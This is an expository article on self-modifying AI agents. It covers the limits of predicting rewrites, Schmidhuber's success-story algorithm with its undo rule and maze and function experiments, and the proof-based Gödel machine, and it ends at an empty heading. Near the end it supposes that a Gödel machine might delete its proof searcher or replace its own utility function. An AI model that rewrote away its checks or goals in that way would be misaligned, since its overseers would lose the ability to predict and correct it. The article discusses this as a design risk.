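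Contrary's behavior can be predicted if the question has a time limit. A predictor can determine whether a program will execute REWRITE within its first million steps by simulating it for a million steps. Contrary contains this predictor, so it spends its first million steps running the predictor and reaches the deadline without having rewritten itself. Shortly afterward, the predictor correctly outputs "no". Moser and colleagues use this reasoning to show that a gate can make perfect decisions about a score with a time limit, as long as it also considers only a limited number of updates.

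Contrary also shows why prediction still takes many steps. If a predictor could answer every such question within half a million steps, Contrary would get the answer with half a million steps left, enough to do the opposite before the deadline. So for some programs, a reliable predictor needs almost as long as the program itself. Many programs are easier to predict. A loop that adds 1 to a counter a million times, for example, doesn't need to be simulated. But a program's length is a poor guide to how long it will run. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine with only five states that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six states whose step count has more than 36,000 digits.

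These computing requirements are for one known input. A delivery robot's inputs depend on who walks down the corridor, so engineers would have to simulate the office too, or test every possible input. Melo and colleagues treat 2⁸⁰ possible states as tractable in their preprint, but a single black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable problem may still be intractable, and that an agent certain to halt may still be misaligned.

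In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses chess to illustrate how much computation a finite problem can require. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, each with a correct move, but no computer could examine them all. The paper adds that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for every finite hardware configuration it might turn into, and that no algorithm can provide one for all finite configurations. This is a problem for agents that can keep adding memory. A robot with fixed memory can reach only finitely many configurations, so the answer from Melo and colleagues still holds for it in principle.

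The preprint's main theorem about self-modification is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its next change will alter whether it is safe. The theorem doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion that this is impossible even for programs already known to be safe, and that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can therefore have a lasting safety certificate. In the preprint's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification removes its output for all inputs but one. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts that outcome is right about all of them. Engineers can also certify a robot that alternates forever between two tested route planners, even though it never stops changing. The conclusion does hold for an agent whose next version could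 be any program, because Rice showed that checking such a version is undecidable.

A time limit can also hide a loss of ability. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that any gate would accept if it measured the time-limited score perfectly. Suppose the first version of an agent solves all ten tasks on a test, but too slowly to get credit for any. Each update makes the agent fast enough to get credit for one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline.

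Sometimes engineers can avoid prediction. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that checks each of the agent's outputs and replaces any unacceptable output with a safe one. A filter on motor commands could cap the robot's speed at walking pace and stop it if the planner took too long to respond. This would work for any planner the robot might write, even one that nobody has read, provided that the robot can't rewrite the filter. But somebody has to define what is unacceptable, and a filter that checks one command at a time can miss harm from a sequence of acceptable commands.

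### Predicting the result without the steps

No filter can guarantee that the robot will deliver more parcels after rewriting its planner. Engineers may still have good reason to expect more deliveries, even if they can't predict what the new planner will look like.

*Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and could expect it to succeed. The term refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about minds greater than his own. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the programmers lose only the ability to predict the moves without a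 machine. They could still predict them by running a second copy of Deep Blue, which would have to repeat all the calculations.

A spectator can be confident about the result of a chess game without being sure of the moves. If she has a one-half probability of guessing each of Deep Blue's next 40 moves, and the guesses are independent, her chance of guessing them all is about one in a trillion. She may still be 95 percent sure that Deep Blue will win.

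The spectator's confidence that Deep Blue will win can't come from her forecasts of single moves. An imaginary second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, with the probabilities that she would give to Deep Blue's moves in that position. She makes the same forecast for both players' next move, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought very unlikely, she infers that it has found something she missed, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she infers that it is a random mistake. She can hold all these beliefs only because she lacks the computing power to follow every possible game to its end. Lipman's chooser is ignorant about her 500-digit number in the same way.

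The spectator can predict that Deep Blue will win because she knows that it selects moves by their estimated chance of winning, and its record shows that the estimates are good. If it selected moves by their chance of losing, its skill would make her prediction less likely to be right. She also can't predict anything that winning doesn't require, such as how many pawns it will have left.

If engineers know that a robot rewrites its planner only when it expects the change to increase parcel deliveries, and that these expectations have usually been correct, they can predict more deliveries without knowing any of the new planner's code. They can't predict that the robot will stay slow near people, unless its utility function includes this or a filter enforces it. If they don't know the robot's goal, they can predict only changes that would serve almost any goal, such as faster code that gives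 the same results.

Self-modification can undermine the knowledge behind such predictions. Deep Blue used the same method to choose every move in a game, but a robot that can rewrite the code it uses to evaluate changes may judge its next change by a different standard. A record of good changes under the old standard is then weak evidence. Both the engineers and the robot need grounds to believe that each change preserves the robot's goal as well as its skill. *Embedded Agency* calls this requirement Vingean reflection, in which an agent trusts its future self to pursue its goals intelligently without being able to predict exactly what that self will do. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to formal attempts to meet this requirement because it limits how far a system can trust its own proofs.

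Even an agent that never changes its code needs a mild form of this trust when it estimates the value of thinking for another minute.

When the best choice is easy to find, Vingean uncertainty disappears. A good player of noughts and crosses can list the moves that another good player might make. Similarly, engineers who know how long learning takes and how much it helps can work out when a competent agent will learn. Once the agent can estimate the benefit better than the engineers can, they may still expect it to choose good times to learn, but they can't predict those times.

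## The success-story algorithm, which undoes changes that reward does not support

Engineers who can't predict whether a change will help an agent can let the agent make it, measure the reward that follows, and restore the old version if the reward is disappointing. The success-story algorithm does this automatically throughout the agent's life. Schmidhuber introduced the method in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), and he and his colleagues published a revised version with new experiments in 1997. Their agents have a self-modifying policy, which can select actions that change the policy itself, so one change can affect which changes the agent makes later and how often.

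These agents live once, from time 0 to a final time T, without the clock resetting between tasks. Every action, including learning, uses some of this time. If a robot stops for ten minutes to rework its routes, its reward per minute drops, and the algorithm counts that drop against the new routes. An agent that calculates the value of a computation has to estimate beforehand how much reward it will lose by spending time on it. The success-story algorithm needs no such estimate, because it compares rewards after the agent has spent the time.

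### The stack and the test

Before an action changes part of the policy, the agent saves a copy of the old part on a stack, a list from which only the newest entry can be removed. The stack also contains tags, each of which records the time of an earlier evaluation and the total reward the agent had received by then. The entries above a tag come from changes the agent made after that evaluation.

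Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t. An evaluation at time t works as follows:

1. If the stack has no tag, the algorithm adds the tag (t, R(t)) and the evaluation ends.
2. Otherwise, it reads the newest tag, (t′, R(t′)), and the tag before it, (t″, R(t″)). If there is no earlier tag, it uses time 0 and reward 0.
3. It compares the reward per step since t′ with the reward per step since t″.
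4. If the agent has earned more per step since t′, all remaining changes stay. The algorithm adds the tag (t, R(t)) and the evaluation ends.
5. If not, it restores the old policy parts from above the tag for t′, removes that tag, and goes back to 1.

Suppose tags for the times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ survive an evaluation. A chain of inequalities then holds, which Schmidhuber and colleagues call the success-story criterion:

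R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(tₙ))/(t − tₙ)

The first term is the agent's average reward over its whole life. Each later term is the agent's average reward since a surviving group of changes began, and these averages must rise from one group to the next.

The algorithm can enforce the whole chain by comparing only the two newest tags. The average reward since t″ combines the average between t″ and t′ with the average since t′, so the newest changes pass exactly when the agent has earned more per step since t′ than between t″ and t′. The older groups passed the same kind of comparison when the algorithm added the tags above them, and those past rewards can't change.

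The criterion holds in any environment, even if the agent can't observe everything that matters. Many proofs about reinforcement learning, including the standard ones for Q-learning, need stronger assumptions. But an agent can satisfy the criterion by never changing anything, so the criterion alone doesn't guarantee improvement.

### The same change at two evaluation times

Suppose one surviving group of changes began at time 20, when the agent's total reward was 5, and another began at time 60, when the total was 25. The next evaluation could come at time 100 or not until time 160.

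| Reward per step | Evaluation at time 100, total reward 60 | Evaluation at time 160, total reward 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Over the whole life | 60/100 = 0.600 | 66/160 = 0.413 |
| Since time 20 | 55/80 = 0.688 | 61/140 = 0.436 |
| Since time 60 | 35/40 = 0.875 | 41/100 = 0.410 |
| Result | Both groups stay | The algorithm undoes the changes from time 60 and keeps those from time 20 |

The agent earned a reward of 20 between times 20 and 60, or 0.5 per step, so the later changes must be followed by more than 0.5 per step. If reward arrives steadily at 0.1 per step after time 100, they pass any evaluation up to time 137 and fail from time 138 onward.

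Passing the check at time 100 also does not protect the changes permanently. The algorithm would add a tag for time 100, and at time 160 it would compare the reward per step since that tag (0.1) with the reward per step since time 60 (0.41). It would undo anything the agent had changed since time 100, and then the changes from time 60 as well. Schmidhuber (2011) writes in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* that the agent remains ready to undo any self-modification from any earlier point in its life.

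The changes from time 60 may not have caused the drop. Perhaps somebody closed a corridor at time 100. In his 1994 report, Schmidhuber acknowledges that the agent can't tell whether its reward has changed because the task changed or because of its own earlier actions. The algorithm also can't reverse what the agent has done to the world. If the new routes wore out the robot's wheels, restoring the old routes won't repair them.

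A harmful change can also remain in place if the agent makes a much better one before the next evaluation, because the algorithm measures only their combined effect. Schmidhuber expects that useless changes typically last for this reason, and notes that the agent can still correct them with further changes.

Judging a change by everything that follows it also has an advantage, because a change that earns no reward by itself can share the credit for later improvements that it makes easier to find. The more recent Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a similar idea. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes it as a system that chooses which agents to build on based on the success of their descendants.

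### Letting the policy time its own evaluations

When rewards arrive after unknown delays, nobody can choose a good evaluation time in advance. In *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, an informal re-implementation in a tiny maze, reward fell whenever the goal moved, and the strict rule then undid every change on the stack. The programmer stopped this by requiring at least 200 steps of experience before any change could be tested. With that minimum, the agent solved 83 percent of its late attempts, compared with 70 percent for an agent that never undid anything. An agent that started from scratch for each goal solved all of its late attempts, so there was little reason to keep old knowledge in a maze this easy.

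Schmidhuber and colleagues let the policy influence the timing instead. In their most flexible design, the policy is a row of program cells, each holding a probability for every instruction. The agent draws an instruction from the current cell and its arguments from the next few, executes it, and moves on. Most instructions are simple, such as adding two numbers or jumping back to the first cell, but two control learning.

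IncProb is the only instruction that changes the policy. It raises the probability of one instruction in one cell by 15 percent and rescales the rest, but no probability can fall below 0.001. IncProb itself has a probability in each cell, so the agent can use it to make its own learning more or less frequent.

EndSelfMod controls when the algorithm evaluates the agent's changes. The first IncProb after an evaluation opens a self-modification sequence, and EndSelfMod closes it. EndSelfMod also takes a number, and IncProb then has no effect until the agent has received that many more non-zero rewards. The algorithm then runs the next evaluation. The agent can delay this evaluation by using EndSelfMod later or giving it a larger number.

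Some good changes need this protection from early evaluation. Suppose a robot replaces its route table in two stages and delivers more slowly until both are complete. When it starts, at time 20, it has earned a total reward of 8. The total reaches 20 at time 60, after the first stage, and 60 at time 100. At time 60, the average reward per step is 0.3 since the start of the change and 0.33 over the whole life, so an evaluation then would lead the algorithm to restore the old table. If the sequence stays open until time 100, the averages are 0.65 and 0.6, and the algorithm keeps both stages.

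In the 1994 version, the algorithm ran after every instruction unless a self-modification sequence was open. If the agent closed a sequence before any reward had arrived, the reward per step since the sequence began was zero, and an agent that had been earning any reward immediately lost the changes. The agent therefore had to learn to keep the sequence open until enough reward arrived. Schmidhuber gives two reasons why it couldn't wait indefinitely without penalty. Waiting takes time, which lowers the average reward per step, and the agent always has some probability of drawing EndSelfMod, which closes the sequence, so the expected delay is finite. With a minimum probability of 0.001, the expected delay is at most about 1,000 instructions.

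In the 1997 version, an evaluation has to wait for non-zero rewards, which is a weakness. A change that stops the agent from earning any reward also postpones the evaluation that would undo it, and after EndSelfMod the agent can't use IncProb to repair the damage. The minimum probabilities give the agent some chance of earning a reward by luck, but that could take a very long time. Penalties would avoid this delay, since a negative reward also counts as non-zero.

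Influence over the timing of evaluations can also preserve useless changes. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for ten steps, then nothing for ten steps, and this cycle repeats whatever the robot does. It makes a useless change at time 20, when its total reward is 10. At time 30, its average reward per step since the change is 1, compared with 0.67 over its whole life, so the algorithm keeps the change. At time 40, both averages are 0.5, and the algorithm undoes the change because the average since the change must be higher. A policy that tends to trigger evaluations at the end of good stretches would therefore keep useless changes, possibly including the ones that gave it this tendency.

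In 2011, Schmidhuber wrote that the algorithm automatically learns to extend evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The algorithm does put some pressure on the agent to do this, because an agent that evaluates too soon loses good changes by chance. But in the example just given, the pressure is towards well-timed evaluations rather than reliable ones, and the 1997 experiments did not test which pressure is stronger.

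### What the surviving changes guarantee

The agent decides when to change itself and what to change, but an outer loop compares rewards and restores old parts of the policy. Schmidhuber's 1994 report describes this loop as unmodifiable. The criterion therefore holds after every evaluation, whatever the policy has become, and engineers can confirm this from the tags without understanding any of the changes.

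The guarantee covers only past reward. Until the next evaluation, the agent assumes that changes which have survived so far will remain useful. It has only one life, so its only measurement of each change is the average reward since that change was made. It can't go back and find out what would have happened without the change. The algorithm also keeps a change after any increase in average reward, however small, without statistically testing whether chance could explain the increase.

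Schmidhuber and colleagues also say that the algorithm doesn't ensure that an agent earns more in each successive hour or ever finds the best policy, and that they can say nothing general about how fast the agent improves. If reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, no change can survive. *Goedel Machines* adds that a method that measures usefulness doesn't necessarily favour provably optimal changes, whereas the Gödel machine requires a proof before it changes itself.

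Nor does the criterion protect anything that reward leaves out, such as a limit on the robot's speed near people.

The stack can grow throughout the agent's life, so it may run out of space. Schmidhuber suggested overwriting the oldest entries when this happens. The algorithm could then no longer undo the oldest changes, however badly they turned out later. This seemed a small loss, because in his early experiments the algorithm rarely undid anything except changes from the ten most recent useful sequences.

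### Goals in a maze

A 1997 experiment tested the undo rule in a labyrinth of 23 by 23 squares. The agent could detect only whether the squares ahead, to the left and to the right were free. It looked for routes using Levin search, which tries programs earlier if they have shorter running times and more probable instructions. Whenever a program reached a goal, the agent raised the probabilities of that program's instructions, so later searches tried similar programs sooner.

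The agent first had to find four goals in each of ten rounds. The researchers then added more distant goals one at a time, until there were seven, with ten rounds for each set. In some runs they reset all probabilities whenever the set changed, and in others the agent kept what it had learned.

| | Reset when the goals change | No resets |
|---|---|---|
| Without the success-story algorithm | 1,670,000 steps in total, 377 changes in force at the end | 1,820,000 steps, 996 changes |
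| With the algorithm | 1,050,000 steps, 61 changes | 873,000 steps, 63 changes |

Without the algorithm, the agent did worse when it kept its experience from earlier tasks than when it started afresh. Adding the algorithm reversed this, even though only about 6 percent of the changes remained at the end. This supports the view that the agent benefited from earlier tasks because the algorithm removed changes that fitted those tasks too closely.

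The fifth and sixth goals show how this happened. The shortest program for the fifth goal ended with an instruction to walk until blocked and then turn right. The best program for the sixth goal differed only in ending with a jump to an earlier instruction. After reaching the fifth goal, the agent had made jumps unlikely, so its search for the sixth took a long time and its reward per step fell. The algorithm then undid some recent changes, which made jumps more likely again, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner.

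The researchers chose the best learning rate for each version separately, so the totals compare each version at its best. With other settings the difference could be larger. Without the algorithm or resets, only small learning rates worked, while the agent with the algorithm solved every task at all the rates they tried, from 0.01 to 0.95. But in the last round with each set of goals, the agent that used the algorithm and kept its experience needed 9,920 steps in total, compared with 6,230 with resets. Its old knowledge helped it find acceptable routes quickly but also led it to settle on somewhat worse ones.

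This agent had no choice about timing, because an evaluation followed each search and a change to the probabilities followed each success. The results are good evidence that the undo rule worked in one maze, but they don't show that an agent can choose when to learn or evaluate.

### Functions, and how often the agent changed itself

Another experiment used IncProb and EndSelfMod. The agent received random numbers x, y and z and earned a reward of 1 when it correctly calculated a function of them. The function became harder as the agent improved, starting with x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z.

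After about 100 million attempts, the agent could calculate the eighth power almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracted twice, squared the result three times, and jumped back to the start. The agent modified itself about 500,000 times, and only about 200 of those modifications remained valid at the end.

Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ attempts for the hardest function. This comparison is weak because random search wouldn't have had the easier functions to learn from first. The researchers didn't run the same agent without the success-story algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from undoing changes.

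In a typical run, the agent soon used IncProb to make IncProb much more frequent. Near the end of its life, when it had little left to learn, it made IncProb rare again. An agent that weighed the gains from learning against the time it takes would also learn less once it had mastered the last task. This agent reached a similar pattern by changing its own probabilities, without ever calculating those gains. One curve can't prove that it slowed down because it had little left to learn, and the researchers say the plot gives only a vague idea of what is going on.

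The policy also had less control over evaluation than the design allows. The agent could choose when to end each self-modification sequence, but the researchers fixed the delay that followed at five non-zero rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can learn a suitable delay.

In one of Schmidhuber's 1994 experiments, an agent had to write the correct numbers into 30 variables, and every 1,000 steps it received one point for each correct variable. It modified its probabilities 36,729 times in its first million steps and 9,045 times in the second million. After ten million steps it made about 4,000 changes per million steps, and later about 6,600. This agent learned less and less often early in its life, while the agent with the functions learned more and more often. The two agents had different tasks and instruction sets, and someone who knew only the learning method couldn't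 have predicted either pattern.

Improvement was just as hard to predict. The agent's average score rose from 1.4 to 23.7 out of 30 over a billion steps, but not steadily. It first got 21 variables right after 109 million steps and didn't beat that record for almost 100 million more. Then it set four new records in less than 18 million steps. Schmidhuber concludes that an observer can never rule out that an agent which seems stuck will suddenly find a change that makes many others possible.

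Other learners can also change an agent's task. Schmidhuber and colleagues report an experiment in which two agents had to fetch keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. At first they reached it about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. By the end of a billion cycles, an attempt took on average one-sixtieth as long. In a chase among three agents, each received 1 for catching its prey and −1 for being caught. They lost a lot of reward, but kept changes that were followed by slower losses. An engineer could not tell from the success-story criterion alone that the agents' total rewards were negative.

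### Agents that learn when to train their perception

These agents had no neural network to interpret what they observed. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, a manuscript from March 2019, added one and let the agent decide when to modify it and when to rely on it. The most elaborate version used a deep recurrent Q-network, a network with memory that estimates the future reward of each move. One instruction trained the network on stored experience. Another let the network control the agent's moves until the agent reached a situation it had chosen or ran out of time. The agent could also end its self-modification sequences at any time, which directly started an evaluation.

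The experiments compared this agent with the same kind of network trained on a fixed schedule. In easy mazes, the fixed-schedule network finished with about 70 percent of the best possible reward per step, compared with just over 60 percent for the self-modifying agent. In difficult mazes with random starting positions, the self-modifying agent finished at about 50 percent and the fixed-schedule network at about 40 percent. The difference in average lifetime reward was not statistically significant in the difficult mazes, but with random starting positions the self-modifying agent got stuck significantly less often.

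It also trained its network less often than the fixed schedule did. This is closer to a test of choosing when to learn than anything in the 1997 experiments, but the manuscript attributes the advantage to how the agent used the network, not to when the network was trained. Early on, the agent relied on the network for 70 to 90 percent of moves near the goal, where the network was accurate, and for only 20 to 60 percent in misleading corridors. The agent also explored more where it was lost.

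Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about the original method. First, only moves in the maze took time, so the agent didn't have to weigh learning against earning reward, a central idea of the 1997 design. Second, the changes from training the network never went on the stack, on the grounds that the training method already evaluated them, so the success-story algorithm couldn't undo them.

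The experiments show that a change on the stack can pass its early evaluations and still be removed later. The number of surviving changes rose sharply just before the end of the agents' lives. The newest changes had faced only a few evaluations, and the algorithm had not yet had time to remove those that wouldn't raise reward in the long run.

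## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but its original software allows a rewrite only once the machine has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The success-story algorithm instead lets an agent change itself and then checks the reward that follows. Schmidhuber introduced the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, in *Gödel Machines* (2003, revised until 2006).

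The machine starts with two programs that run in parallel. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary method, such as Q-learning. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of the solver, of itself, or of both. The searcher reasons from axioms, which are statements that it accepts without proof. In a delivery robot, the axioms would describe:

- what each instruction does to the computer's memory
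- the rewards for deliveries and the costs of computing and moving
- what the designers know about the office, such as how often the lift breaks down
- the utility function
- the initial contents of memory, including the code of both programs
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text.

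### The target theorem

The robot has a single life of T steps. Its utility function is the total reward it can expect from now on:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here, s is the complete state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and r is the reward at each step. Designers can use any other utility function they can write down formally, such as reward in the worst case. Searching for proofs takes steps, so the sum accounts for the time the search uses.

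The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a proof and a program called switchprog that would carry out a rewrite. It keeps going until it has proved a target theorem, which has this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Switchbit is one bit of memory that starts at 0. The symbol ⊕ means setting this bit to the given value in the machine's state at time t₁. If the bit is 1, the machine transfers control to switchprog; if it is 0, the machine keeps running its present code, including the search for other rewrites. The theorem is therefore that switching at t₁ has a higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. To prove it, the machine only has to establish which utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly.

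Six instructions control the proof and the rewrite:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom | Adds an axiom to the current proof |
| apply-rule | Derives a new theorem from two earlier ones by a rule of logic |
| delete-theorem | Removes a theorem to free memory |
| set-switchprog | Chooses the program that would carry out the rewrite |
| state2theorem | Turns the present contents of part of the memory into a theorem |
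| check | Tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem and, if so, starts the switch |

None of these instructions can add a theorem that doesn't follow from the axioms or from what the machine has observed, so a finished proof needs no separate check. With state2theorem, the machine can use its sensor readings in a proof, or run a program and record the output, which is sometimes faster than deducing it. state2theorem has no effect on memory that would change while the machine was reading it.

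The theorem includes a time, t₁, because checking and switching take time. Suppose the searcher finishes a proof at step 5,000 for a switch at step 5,500. If check needs 800 steps, it will finish too late, and the searcher will have to prove the theorem again for a later t₁. If check finishes early, it sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and then starts switchprog.

### Why a proof also settles the timing

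In the earlier example with 200 steps left, the agent earned 210 if it never learned, 228 if it learned immediately and 236 if it learned 10 steps later. A Gödel machine in this position doesn't start learning too early if its searcher would find the later switch. Leaving the code unchanged would then be worth 236, so the target theorem for an immediate switch is false. The theorem for a switch 10 steps later is true, and the machine may be able to prove it.

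Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem generalizes this. It assumes that the axioms are free of contradictions. If the machine has proved a target theorem, then starting the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. This follows because the machine can either switch or continue searching, and the value of continuing already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. If one of those rewrites made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false.

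Suppose a machine with 1,000 steps left earns a reward of 1 per step. Rewrite A would raise this to 1.2 but delete the searcher, for a total of 1,200. Rewrite B would raise it to 1.5, but the searcher hasn't found it yet. If the searcher would find B after 100 steps, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 1.5 = 1,450, and the machine should not switch to A. If finding B would take 700 steps, waiting is worth only 1,150, and A is the better choice. In the first case, a version of A that kept the searcher would be better still, because the machine would earn 1.2 per step until it switched to B, for a total of 1,470.

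"Optimal" is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. In the 200-step example, suppose the searcher would never find the later switch. Leaving the code alone is then worth 210, so the machine can correctly prove that it should switch immediately and earn 228, although the later switch would have earned 236. In an article for Serious Science, Schmidhuber says that such a proof implies that no alternative rewrite is better. This is true only of alternatives that the existing searcher would find, and only after subtracting what the machine loses while it waits for them.

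The axioms also have to be true. Consistent axioms can still describe the office incorrectly, and a valid proof from them may then lead to a harmful rewrite.

A proof that a rewrite raises total utility must also account for later rewrites, because the first one affects which rewrites the machine will make afterwards. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate level for learning how to learn, and no level above that. But the machine must then reason about what its successor will prove, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that.

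### Replacing a slow subroutine

Suppose a delivery robot looks up the room for each parcel in a directory of 1,000 rooms, sorted by number. Its original subroutine reads the whole directory, which takes 1,000 steps. The searcher has written a replacement that looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the room, and repeats until it finds the room, which takes at most 40 steps. A delivery takes 5,000 steps with the old subroutine and earns a reward of 1. The solver has 10 million steps left, and installing the replacement would use 2,000 of them.

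The machine has to prove that:

1. Both subroutines give the same answer for every room. This requires a sorted directory, so the searcher reads the directory with state2theorem and shows that no other code will change the order.
2. The replacement takes at most 40 steps, which follows from the hardware axioms.
3. Switchprog overwrites the old subroutine and nothing else, finishes within 2,000 steps, and then restarts the solver and the searcher.
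4. The robot will make enough deliveries to recover the cost. Each lookup saves at least 960 steps, so the third lookup recovers the 2,000 steps. The axioms about the office must imply that parcels will keep arriving.
5. Continuing to search with the old subroutine in place would not be better.

If the robot finds no other rewrite, it will complete 2,000 deliveries with the old subroutine and at least 2,474 with the new one. With only 12,000 steps left, it would complete two deliveries either way. The target theorem would then be false, because it requires a strictly higher utility. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes itself whenever it can prove that the change won't lower its utility.

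The fifth point is the hardest to prove, because the searcher might be about to find an even faster subroutine. But this rewrite leaves the searcher intact, so the robot could still install the faster one afterwards. The first switch would then have wasted 2,000 steps, less than half the time one delivery takes. The robot only has to prove that the expected gain exceeds this possible loss. If the rewrite deleted the searcher, the robot would instead have to prove an upper limit on the value of everything the searcher might ever have found.

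Schmidhuber gives the example of rewriting a subroutine of the proof searcher to run twice as fast. He argues that such a change may be easy to prove useful, since installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. He also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify in general than complete ones.

### Useful rewrites without a proof

In 1931 Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem. If a consistent system of axioms includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, then some true statements have no proof in that system.

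Gödel constructed a statement G whose meaning is that the system contains no proof of G. If the system did contain a proof of G, it could also prove that this proof exists, because a proof is a finite text that can be checked by mechanical steps. The system would then prove both G and a statement that contradicts G. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, so G is true.

A Gödel machine can miss a useful rewrite because its axioms can't prove every true statement. Suppose G is a true statement they can't prove, and they state that a new route planner will earn 2 per step if G is true and nothing if G is false, while the old planner earns 1. The new planner is better, but a proof of this would also prove G. The designers could add G as an axiom, but the enlarged system would have its own unprovable true statement.

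People can recognise that G is true, and some researchers have inferred that machines will always be inferior to people. Schmidhuber (2007) calls this inference mistaken. People who accept G assume that the axioms are consistent, and they have no general method for confirming this either. In his 2003 report, he makes a similar point about self-improvement, arguing that human programmers can't do much if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful. This claim is too strong, since programmers regularly install changes that have only passed tests, and many of those changes work.

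Lack of time rules out many more rewrites than incompleteness does. The original searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that generate proofs. It gives each technique w a probability P(w) that falls with the technique's length. In phase i, it runs each sufficiently probable technique for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps, so each technique's time limit doubles each phase.

If the programming language has 100 instructions, a technique of 10 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Even if that technique needs only 1,000 steps to produce its proof, it can't finish until 2ⁱ reaches 10²³. The search could take on the order of 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. Each additional instruction in the technique multiplies the search time by 100.

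Schmidhuber shows that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest technique would need. In this example the constant is about 10²⁰. The machine may later rewrite the searcher to reduce such constants, but it first has to find a proof with the original searcher. Schmidhuber therefore leaves open the practical question of which useful theorems designers should supply as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

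### What an observer knows in advance

A Gödel machine's trigger condition is a proof. An engineer who has the axioms and the original code knows what the machine must prove before its first rewrite, but she doesn't know when it will find a proof or what the rewrite will change. Until that rewrite, she can predict the machine's behaviour as well as she can predict its solver's. A second copy of the machine would give her advance notice only if it ran faster than the original and she knew the inputs beforehand.

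If she has a proof technique that works, she can use its probability and running time to calculate the latest date by which the searcher will find the proof, unless another rewrite comes first. Without such a technique, she has to look for proofs herself. The earliest date is also hard to establish, because she would have to show that no other technique succeeds sooner.

The first rewrite may change even the rule for accepting later ones. Switchprog can change everything except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. Schmidhuber expects that the machine will usually keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the search. But if the best strategy is to press a lever forever as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher. It may even replace its utility function if it can prove that doing so is better according to the old one. It could also spend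 more time on the solver and less on the search, or run experiments to learn about the environment. A machine with a 100-year lifetime might spend 10 years building itself a faster computer.

An engineer can therefore rely more on the original utility function than on any particular piece of code, but the function doesn't protect anything it omits.

Unlike the success-story algorithm, the Gödel machine has no separate retention rule. If it adopts a bad rewrite because of a false axiom, it undoes the rewrite only when its new code leads it to do so.

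### Proofs about real environments

One objection Schmidhuber answers is that exact proofs make little sense in an uncertain world. He replies that the machine can prove statements about probabilities and expected rewards. People do this too, and machine learning research contains many proofs about methods that work with random data.

In one of his examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 pm, and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that it should change its plans now, set off, and leave the details for later.

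His reply does show that uncertainty doesn't prevent formal proof, but choosing the axioms is difficult. If they allow the environment to follow any computable rule, almost any rewrite will make the machine do worse in some permitted environment. The machine can then prove little unless its axioms also give these environments different weights, and the result depends on the weights. If the axioms are narrow enough to make proofs easy, they may be wrong. The proof about the shops needs an axiom about closing times, and if that axiom leaves out public holidays, the proof is useless on those days.

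False axioms can make any rewrite provable. Suppose the axioms imply that the lift always works, and the robot then observes that the lift has broken down. The robot's theorems now contradict each other, and in standard logic a contradiction makes every statement provable, including the target theorem for any rewrite. Schmidhuber points out that statements with a probability below 1 don't necessarily lead to contradictions when events turn out differently. He suggests that a probabilistic version may be the most realistic one, because physical computers make errors too.

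Finding the proofs may also be too hard. Zhang, a PhD student in Toronto, writes that assuming a searcher that can compute expected utility "almost feels like cheating". He considers the proof searcher the hard part and the solver little more than a starting point. If a Gödel machine would amount to general intelligence, building one must be as hard as building general intelligence any other way. Schmidhuber answers that the machine only has to compare two utilities, that automated search has contributed to major proofs such as that of the four-colour theorem, and that people face the same limits when a proof is hard to find. These answers make some proofs plausible, especially for faster code that gives the same results, but they provide no evidence that a machine could prove that a new strategy for dealing with people in a corridor is better. Later self-editing systems mostly test such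 changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

### Attempts to build one

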